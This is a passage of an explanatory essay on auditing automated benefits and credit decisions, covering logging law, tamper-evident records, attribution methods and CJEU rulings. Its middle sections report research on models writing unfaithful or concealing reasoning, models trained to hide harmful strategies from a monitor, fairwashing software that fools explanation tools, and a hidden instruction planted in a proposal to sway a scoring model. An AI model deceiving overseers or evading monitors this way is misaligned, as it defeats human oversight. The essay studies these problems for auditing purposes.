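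| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Log entries, staff instructions, how long each household waited |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier findings, repairs, who received which records |

The idea comes from English administrative law. Courts generally ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether they would have decided the same way. For example, an official has to consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check whether a decision involving software was reached properly without understanding how the model works. The reviewer would look at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on, what inputs it received for the particular case, and what the official did with the output.

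This is one reason they prefer reviewability to explaining the model. Another is that many faults begin outside the model, such as in the system's purpose or in a mistaken assumption about how staff will use it, so explaining the model wouldn't reveal them. They also object that explanations put the burden on the people affected, who would have to understand a model they didn't choose and then work out how to challenge it. In their view, concentrating on models can also lead organisations to overlook recording the human decisions around them.

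The argument is convincing for questions about purpose, authority and procedure, but weaker for questions about a factor's influence. The design records may list the postcode among the inputs, but an auditor would still have to test the model to find out whether the postcode served as a proxy for place of birth. Cobbe and colleagues recognise this danger and allow the records of a model's use to include explanations of the model.

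They insist that an organisation record what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. The benefits office's instructions may require a caseworker to read each file before confirming a review, but they don't prove that anyone did. They also warn against keeping everything, because a huge archive can make the important documents hard to find and put the privacy of vulnerable people at risk. The records should be relevant to whoever will examine the system, accurate, proportionate and understandable.

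An office that buys its software also needs a contract that obliges the supplier to provide information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because the company that owned the system claimed intellectual property in it. They accept that good records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them. Their framework is for deciding what to record, and they did not test whether such records help reviewers find more faults.

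### The logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes logging compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment and public benefits. Under Article 12, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

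- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation

These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person affected. A log kept for them may help with an explanation, but a provider could design one that shows a rise in errors across thousands of claims and is of little use to a single claimant.

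Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits system, the article does not mention the model version, the score or the threshold. Guidance for engineers in aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* fills some of the gap by pairing a log of the model's outputs with records of its training runs and data versions.

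Two other articles govern how long organisations keep the logs. Solozobov quotes Article 19, which requires providers to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets the same minimum for deployers, but only for logs "under their control" and unless another law provides otherwise. If the benefits office's software runs on the supplier's computers, the log may not be under the office's control. If a claimant complains after eight months, the entry may no longer exist, unless the office had decided that the system's purpose required keeping it longer.

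None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), providers and deployers have until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers recruitment and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The legislators said they delayed the deadlines because technical standards and national authorities were late. Mahale notes that the Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the logs that could support an explanation become compulsory.

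Even a log that complies with the law may not be enough for an audit. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still be inadequate for the human oversight that Article 14 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and software operate a system together, its logs typically cover inputs, outputs, versions and errors, but many serious failures arise because nobody was sure who was responsible for a task, or because a supervisor did not step in. The benefits office could log every score correctly and still have no record that its caseworkers thought the supplier was checking the unusual ones.

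### Proof of what ran

A log is weak evidence if the organisation under audit can edit it. Articles 12 and 26 do not require logs to be tamper-proof, but there are well-established ways to make changes detectable. In a *hash chain*, the program computes a code for each record from the record itself and the code before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous code, and $H$ is a function that in practice gives a different result whenever its inputs differ. If somebody changes record 40, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. The office could hide the change by recomputing the codes from record 40 onward, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest code.

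This protects a record only after the program has written it, so if a caseworker enters the wrong reason, the chain preserves that wrong reason. Solozobov notes that in one classic design, an attacker who takes over the system cannot secretly alter earlier entries, but can delete them or add false ones from then on. Unchangeable records can also conflict with people's right under European data protection law to have their data erased.

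*Remote attestation* gives an outsider evidence of which software a distant computer ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for agencies that use a language model to help assess research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want proof that the agency used the approved version on the text they submitted.

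In his design, the model runs in a protected part of the processor that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. When the model starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and its settings and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. She also sends a fresh random number, which the processor must include in its report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. For each proposal, the system signs a record that links the original file, the text the model received, the model and scoring guide, and the result.

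The link between the original file and the model's text matters because an applicant might use white letters on a white page to hide an instruction to award full marks. Bicakci's system would remove such text before scoring and record the removal. The proposal is a design, and it still relies on the hardware manufacturer. Bicakci notes that attestation certifies only that the right model processed the right input, not that it made a good decision.

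At the benefits office, attestation could show that the software ran the utility function in the file, which is one condition of the strong claim about utility functions. It could also let an auditor confirm that nobody altered the payroll figure between its arrival and the decision, but it could not show her whether the figure belonged to the right man or which inputs had raised the model's estimate. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds that the AI Act points towards a need to attest model versions but does not define a method.

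### Food as "not an essential need"

The reason code is the log field that comes closest to explaining why a decision was made, but it may prove little, as a case from New Zealand shows. The country's Ministry of Social Development gives Special Needs Grants to people who urgently need money for food. In September 2026, 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* reported on documents obtained under the Official Information Act. Over six years, the ministry had refused more than 8,000 applications for food, recording as the reason that food was "not an essential need".

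The ministry called this an administrative error. Graham Allpress, one of its managers, explained that some categories in the system apply only to certain payments, and that staff had selected the wrong one. He said that this "does not mean the underlying decision was incorrect". He added that the ministry had processed more than 8.5 million applications in that time, so the wrong code appeared in 0.094% of them.

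That percentage understates the problem, because most applications are approved and never need a refusal code. The ministry says it approves about 94 to 96% of food grant applications each year. If that rate held for all 8.5 million, it refused between 340,000 and 510,000, and the impossible reason appears on roughly one refusal in fifty.

The ministry had known about this kind of error for years. Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* reported in 2021 on a woman in Lower Hutt who had asked for $20 for food after spending her money on a vet's bill. A staff member told her by phone that the ministry was refusing because she had spent her last two grants on vet's bills instead of food, but the letter that followed said food was "not an essential need". The ministry said that the letter seemed to have been generated automatically after somebody chose the wrong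 item from a drop-down menu, and that food should never be classified as "not essential". She reapplied and received the $20. Yet according to 1News, staff used the reason increasingly often over the six years.

Staff chose the codes, as Oliver (2026) also reports in *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'*, so no algorithm decided that food was inessential. In the 2021 case, software turned the code into a letter, which is why the letter and the log agreed with each other and both differed from the telephone call. An auditor who compared a thousand letters with their log entries might find that they all matched, but that would show only that the program copied the codes correctly.

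The ministry may be right that many of the refusals were sound, but a wrong code doesn't show whether a decision was right. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of the 8,000 cases, read the notes, listen to any recorded calls and decide each application again. If the notes contain only the code, the reasons for those refusals may be impossible to recover.

The codes also describe the applicant, not the office. Refusals rose between 2023 and 2024, and the ministry said it had not changed its criteria but was returning to its pre-pandemic practices. From December 2023, for example, managers again had to approve some applications. If that made staff more likely to refuse, it helped cause many refusals, but no code about an applicant's circumstances would record it. An investigator would find it only in the wider records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend.

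The log did make it possible to discover the error, since journalists could count the entries and tell they were wrong because the ministry's own policy rules out that reason for food. Leaving the option off the menu for food grants could have prevented the error. Other mistakes would be much harder to spot. In 2025, staff refused more than 18,000 applications because the circumstances "could have been reasonably foreseen", the most common reason. If someone picked that item by accident, or because it was near the top of the list, the entry would look normal.

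## Are the explanations a system gives the reasons it acted on?

A reason code is only as reliable as the staff member who picks it. Software can also produce explanations, and an office may trust these more because nobody chose them from a menu. For a scoring model, a second program usually computes the explanation after the decision, while a language model can write its own. Either kind of explanation can leave out the factor that determined the decision.

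### Explanations from a second program

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a score. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, collects the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The explanation consists of the weights each input receives in that sum.

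SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It starts from a *baseline*, such as the average claim, and switches the inputs one by one to the claimant's own values. Each input gets credit for the change in the score when it switches. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

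Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, $n$ is the number of inputs, $S$ is the set of inputs that switched before $i$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the score once those inputs have switched. Thirty inputs have far too many possible orders to try them all, so programs estimate the average.

SHAP averages over the orders in which inputs can be switched from their baseline values, which helps when inputs can substitute for each other. For example, a system might flag a claim if either the postcode or the doctor's surgery is in the north. When both are in the north and the baseline is a claim from the south, whichever input is switched first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average.

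A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the case that would have altered the decision, such as having 500 less in savings. An auditor can look for such a change by hand, but here a program searches for it.

These methods can identify different factors for the same decision, even when all of them work correctly. Suppose a model gives a claim 3 points for each job the claimant had in the past year and 1 point for each month since she last sent evidence of her income. The office reviews every claim that scores more than 20. The claimant had 4 jobs and last sent evidence 10 months ago, so her claim scores 22.

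| Method | Jobs | Months since evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LIME in its simplest form: points per unit | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP, compared with the average claimant (1 job, 6 months) | 9 | 4 |
| SHAP, compared with the average seasonal worker (4 jobs, 2 months) | 0 | 8 |
| Counterfactual: a change that avoids the review | 3 instead of 4 | 8 instead of 10 |

The number of jobs she had is the main reason she scores higher than most claimants, but it doesn't explain why she scores higher than other seasonal workers, who had just as many. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the same point about larger models, where a relevant input can become irrelevant under another baseline. The counterfactual program also needs a rule for whether one job fewer is a smaller change than two months. If the rule favours changes the claimant can still make, the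 program will advise her to send evidence more often. That advice is useful, but an auditor checking whether the model penalises insecure work needs an explanation that includes the number of jobs.

Such disagreements are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what they count as a disagreement, then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. The paper argues that many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities, and that a disagreement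 is informative only if the methods share such things as the baseline and the way they alter the inputs. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties.

An explanation of this kind is therefore incomplete unless it states its method and baseline. The office should choose both before any complaint arrives. Otherwise, it could try several combinations and send the claimant the result that reflects best on the office.

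### Explanations that look innocent

A dishonest supplier can go further and build software that deceives explanation programs such as LIME and SHAP. These programs test a system with altered copies of a case, many of which combine details that rarely occur together. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack, published by Slack and colleagues in 2020, that exploits this. Their software detects unusual cases and sends them to a harmless model, while it sends ordinary cases to a discriminatory one. The explanation is then based mostly on the harmless model's results, so it presents the system as fair.

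*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack with models that decided real cases solely by a protected trait. Some used data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. LIME and SHAP ranked irrelevant inputs as the most important.

Researchers call this kind of concealment *fairwashing*. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports a later proof that fairwashing is still possible when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations computed afterwards and doesn't inspect the model.

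Researchers have made some progress on defences. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias substantially better than the original methods did. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* proposes a measure of explanation quality that scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones in all its tests. Both defences were tested against a known attack, though, and a supplier who had read about them could try to design around them.

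The attack has to leave real decisions unchanged, because otherwise the software would no longer discriminate. An auditor can therefore look for discrimination in those decisions without any new tool. If the benefits office's software secretly relied on place of birth, comparing flag rates in past claims could still reveal the difference between the groups, however innocent the explanations looked.

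### Reasoning that a language model writes

Language models often write out steps of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and it is *faithful* if it reports the factors that actually produced the answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this definition into parts. Every step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the account must include all the critical causes. They also say the reasoning should be sound, but accept that a model can itself reason badly. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, treat soundness separately, which suits an audit better. For example, if an agent refused a claim because it added up the claimant's income wrongly, a faithful account would include the wrong sum.

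One of two common tests of faithfulness is to edit an agent's reasoning and see whether it still acts the same way. Suppose an agent at the benefits office writes that a claimant's rent receipts are missing, then refers her claim for review. A tester can change the reasoning to say the receipts are complete, then let the agent continue. If it still refers the claim, the missing receipts probably weren't the reason.

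In the other test, the tester adds a hint to the file, such as a note that a manager suspects the claimant, but doesn't edit the agent's reasoning. If the agent then refers a claim it would otherwise have paid, the note changed the decision, and a complete explanation would mention it.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues hinted at an answer by arranging the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, two language models of the time, then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position. When it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

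In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. Their main finding, as Young (2026) summarises it in *Lie to Me*, was that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with its internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Part of its internal activity worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. That method could justify the answer, since it gives the right result, but the model's description left out part of what caused the answer.

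### Hints that models use but do not mention

Newer *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought, do better on the hint test. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 comparison by Chua and Evans in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.

In a much broader study, Young tested twelve reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it or that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Of the 41,832 runs, he examined the 10,276 in which a model had switched to the suggested answer. He then used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

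The rate ranged from 39.7% for the least forthcoming model to 89.9% for the most. Larger models were not reliably better. Two models of the same size, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, had rates of 81.0% and 56.3%. The type of hint mattered too:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
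| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models were least open about harmless influences, the opposite of what an auditor might have expected. For example, an automated agent in a benefits office might mention a suspicious document but not that it had followed a caseworker's earlier opinion.

These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young's second method searched for key phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. Its overall rate was 82.6%, compared with 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. For the professor's opinion, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. One likely reason is that the phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on him. Young's hints were also more explicit than those in earlier work, which may have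 made models more likely to mention them.

In a rough keyword count, he also found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. If the benefits office logs only the text its agent shows to staff, it may discard most of the evidence about what influenced the decision.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

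In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses incomplete accounts with false ones. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so an account may omit a hint without being false. When they ran the test on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the accounts as unfaithful in every setting.

They then applied other tests to the accounts that had failed. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. So the reasoning had contributed to some of those answers, although it never mentioned the hint. They also made the models unlearn single steps of the reasoning. For one model, at least half of the accounts they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

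Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. They reasoned that a model omitting a hint only for brevity should mention it in some attempts. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more attempts made little difference.

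The figure of 90% is less reassuring than it looks. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

and a claimant receives one account, not sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of the account false. But if the manager's note was what changed the decision, an account that discusses only rent receipts would mislead the claimant about what to contest. An auditor could use their method differently, by replaying the decision many times and reading all the accounts for factors that the original left out.

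Developers can train models to do better on such tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that each method improves one measure of faithfulness and may not improve others. Training can also make explanations less faithful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while secretly carrying out harmful strategies. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

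### Reversing the first step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested an agent by altering its reasoning. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, first answered a question normally. A program then replaced the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one, and the agent continued from there to a new answer. Another language model rated the similarity $S$ of the old answer $a$ and the new answer $a^*$ from 0 to 1, which gives a score for how much the reasoning mattered:

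$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

Khanzadeh counted a violation if the two answers were nearly the same despite the contradiction. Violations occurred in 92% of cases for general knowledge and 96% for science, but only 20% for mathematics. In one case, the agent had to start from a denial that people cause global warming, but still ended with almost its original answer.

The difference between subjects is plausible because a model can recall a well-known fact without reasoning about it, but may need the intermediate results of a long calculation. Barez and colleagues discuss similar evidence that models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard. If so, a benefits agent's account of how it added up a year of irregular wages deserves more trust than its account of why a claim seemed suspicious.

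The percentages are weak evidence. Khanzadeh tested one agent and changed only the first step. It is also unclear how many cases each percentage is based on. He describes a set of 500 questions but an audit of 30 reasoning traces, and percentages of 92, 96 and 20 would require at least 40 cases.

The design is also a problem because the agent wrote new later steps. Khanzadeh notes that it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view, and he treats this as evidence that the reasoning is only a narrative. But if the agent wrote "that premise is wrong" and then gave the right answer, the correction may have produced the answer. A better test would hold the later steps fixed, or separately count the cases in which the agent corrected itself in writing.

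### Is an invented rationale still evidence?

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, argue that an audit can use a model's rationale even if it is unfaithful. In their view, a forum that holds someone to account judges the explanation it receives, not the unobservable process behind the action. They treat the model as a stand-in for a responsible actor, without claiming that it is morally responsible. They say that even a rationale the model made up afterwards reveals its priorities and can help trace them to its training data.

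Their experiment supports part of this. They trained three language models further on either everyday moral rules or reversed versions that favoured self-interest. The models then faced 100 dilemmas in which an assistant had to conceal or reveal something. In one, the assistant discovers that an employee is using company computers to mine cryptocurrency. The ordinary version of Meta's Llama model reported him and gave the reason that honesty is the best policy. The version with reversed rules claimed that he was running a simulation, and gave his privacy and reputation as its reasons.

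Two researchers classified a sample of the rationales without knowing which version had written them. For Llama with the reversed rules, 85% of the rationales appealed to self-interest. Words common in the training data also tended to be common in the rationales. An auditor who read the rationales would have had good reason to ask how the supplier had trained the model.

The effect was weaker in another model, Qwen, where about 70% of the rationales still appealed to moral principles. The samples were also small. Nguyen and colleagues read 180 rationales per model, 20 in each of nine conditions, so 85% means 17 out of 20.

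The more serious difficulty is that a rationale reflects the model's instructions as well as its training, as Nguyen and colleagues' own results show. When they added a general instruction to be honest and fair, all the sampled rationales from the same Llama version appealed to moral principles. With the opposite instruction, 85% of the ordinary version's rationales appealed to self-interest. A supplier who wanted respectable explanations could therefore get them by adding a few sentences to the instructions. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the model's conduct depends on both training and instructions, and they recommend documenting both. But an auditor who doesn't know the instructions can't tell whose priorities a rationale reflects.

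They also suggest that rationales can distinguish between identical actions with different motives, such as keeping a secret out of professional duty or out of self-interest. But the model may have made up its rationale. If it would have acted the same way with either rationale, the rationale cannot identify the motive, just as a fitting reason could not settle why the early riser vacuumed.

The argument supports claims about justification better than claims about cause. If a refusal letter gives an unlawful reason, a court can object to that reason whether or not it produced the refusal, because the office offered it as its justification. An incriminating rationale is also more useful to an auditor than a respectable one, because nearly any model can generate a statement that it acted for fairness, while an appeal to the company's reputation is a reason to investigate. It still isn't proof,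 since models sometimes produce false confessions.

### Are people any better?

People also give reasons they did not act on. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave the position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about what would explain such a choice. The models in Turpin's experiment similarly favoured a position and gave other reasons for their answers.

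Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that society may be holding machines to a double standard. A caseworker justifies a decision by what he believed and what he was trying to achieve, and isn't expected to explain what happened in his brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of software should usually take the same form.

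An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is more useful to a claimant than a list of a model's internal numbers, but it still has to name the right beliefs and aims. Suppose a caseworker refers a claim because of a manager's note, then writes an explanation about rent receipts. His explanation is misleading even though it takes the proper form.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding a language model to a higher standard than a person. The first is that others can check people's accounts in important matters against documents and other evidence, while researchers and developers often accept a chain of thought unchecked. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it labelled 217 as relying on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. This is a good reason to check models, but it doesn't show that people are checked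 enough. In New Zealand, for example, thousands of impossible refusal codes for food grants accumulated over six years.

Their second reason is that training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its reasoning, while people do not normally receive such training. That seems too generous to officials, who may learn from experience how to word a decision so that it is upheld on appeal.

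The third reason is the most persuasive. Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity without violating anyone's privacy, whereas it would be wrong to inspect a caseworker's thoughts with a brain scan or a lie detector. Such inspection is still expensive and imprecise for large models, but the hint test is cheap and doesn't require access to the model's internals. An auditor with a stored copy of the agent can run the same claim a hundred times with the manager's note and a hundred times without it, which she could not do with a caseworker.

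## What reasons must a public body give for an automated decision?

A claimant usually can't test a benefits agent by running her claim through it repeatedly. She gets a letter, and *administrative law*, the law on how public bodies use their powers, sets the minimum reasons it must give. The duty varies by country. South Africa's constitution gives people a right to written reasons for administrative action that harms their rights. German authorities that decide in writing must state the main factual and legal grounds that led them to the decision. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts can do so where fairness requires it.

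Reasons allow the person to challenge the decision. If the letter gives the income figure the office used, she can answer with her payslips, but if it gives only the result, she has to guess what went wrong. Courts need reasons too, because a judge reviewing a decision normally asks whether it was lawful and does not decide the claim again. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes written reasons and records as devices that let American judges review expert agencies without repeating the experts' work. He thinks a drawback was that courts came to check procedure, or whether a decision was plausible, more often than whether it was correct.

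Some older laws let public bodies explain less when they automated a decision. German authorities may omit reasons when they issue similar decisions in large numbers or use automatic equipment, unless the circumstances of the case call for reasons. This exception is reasonable for a notice that sets a fixed fee, but hard to defend when an authority refuses a benefit.

### Facts, a rule and the link between them

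The duty mainly requires a justification. The office has to state the facts it found, the legal rule it applied and how the rule leads from those facts to the result. It should also answer the person's main arguments. Suppose the man whom the program matched to a stranger's wages receives this letter: "The payroll register shows that you earned 2,400 in March. The limit is 2,000. You told us that the wages belong to someone else, but the name and date of birth match yours." The letter doesn't mention the code, but he can see what he has to disprove. A letter that gave only a risk score of 0.83 would be useless to him, even if the score matched the log.

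Systems that predict can have trouble supplying a legally valid reason for a decision. If the law grants housing benefit to households below an income limit, the office has to find out what the household earns. It can't refuse a claim on the grounds that a model estimates a 90% chance that the income is too high, since a high probability of being ineligible is not a legal ground for refusal. A probability is a better reason for choosing which claims to check, because the law usually leaves that choice to the office and a check does not decide whether the claimant gets the money. The office would still have to justify a check that delayed payment for a long time.

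### When the cause matters as well

A good justification shows that the office could lawfully have made the decision. Some legal challenges also depend on what in fact produced it, or on what the office was trying to achieve:

| Ground of challenge | Example at the benefits office | What the claimant needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Another man's wages | The figure and its source |
| Wrong legal test | The software counts a loan as income | How the software defines income |
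| Irrelevant factor | A postcode raises the score | Whether the postcode changed the result |
| Discrimination | Correct claims from people born abroad go to review more often | The effect on each group, and which inputs cause it |
| Improper purpose | The office uses reviews to discourage people from claiming | Why the office adopted the system and kept it |

A careful letter can reveal the first two faults but probably not the other three. The caseworker who signs it may not know that the postcode mattered, and an office that wants to discourage claims won't write that down. The claimant then needs internal documents or tests of the system. She may not have to prove intent in a discrimination case, because many legal systems also prohibit unjustified rules that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group.

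American courts usually accept an agency's stated reason without looking for another one behind it. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had added a citizenship question to the census and said he did so to help enforce voting rights. The court agreed that the law allowed him to ask the question, but internal records showed that he had decided to add it before his staff looked for a department willing to request it. The court sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived. A public body could have the same problem if a score decided its cases and a language model then wrote the letters, because the model could produce a lawful reason that had played no part in the decision.

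### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on how closely an explanation must match the actual process. The dispute concerned a private credit check. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that rated her as not creditworthy.

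CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency replied that, because of its trade secrets, it did not have to add anything to what it had already told her. It had told her only that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract.

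An Austrian court decided in CK's favour in 2019, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the decision, thought the agency had done enough, so she sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency should disclose the data it had processed about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that the agency should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU what European law required.

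The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The court reasoned that people need this explanation because they cannot effectively contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand.

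The words "actually applied" mean that the agency must explain how it reached the refusal. A justification that makes the refusal look sensible is not enough if the agency reached it in some other way. The CJEU added that if the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, the agency would have to explain the difference.

### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that an agency must explain which of the person's data the system used and how, in a way she can understand, even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

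The benefits office could therefore not answer the claimant in case B by sending her $pB - c - w(1-p)$. It might instead write that the software estimated a one-in-ten chance of an error in her claim, that it chose her claim because 3,500 was at stake, and that it would have chosen another claim if the sum had been 3,000. All of this is true and she could understand it. But the letter explains only the effect of a different sum. It leaves out which details about her household produced the one-in-ten estimate, and that the software would also have chosen the other claim if the estimate had been 9%. An office that picks the what-if example can pick one that hides an embarrassing input. The duty to identify the data limits this somewhat, but a list of inputs does not show which of them mattered.

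Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but they don't justify withholding the entire explanation. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

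This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves CK dependent on how thoroughly an authority checks the company's explanation. The Austrian judges had worried that a company could send false information. Under the ruling, an authority that receives the formula could check the explanation against it, but CK might have only the plain-language version and no way to check it herself.

### When a score counts as the decision

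A company or public body might try to avoid these duties by having software produce only a score, which a person then uses. The CJEU limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

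Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes, the law would otherwise have a gap. SCHUFA's calculation would count only as preparation, so the person could not demand an explanation from the one company able to give it.

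The ruling does not set a percentage. If caseworkers at a benefits office follow the software's recommendation in 997 of 1,000 cases, the office would probably find it hard to deny that the score determines the outcome. At 700 in 1,000, this would be much less clear. The office can get the count from the log's field for human changes, but it would also need evidence of how caseworkers check the recommendations, such as the time they spend on a file.

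### From credit checks to public agencies

The GDPR applies to public bodies as well as companies, so someone whom an agency has refused can in principle get the kind of explanation that CK won, though there are some complications.

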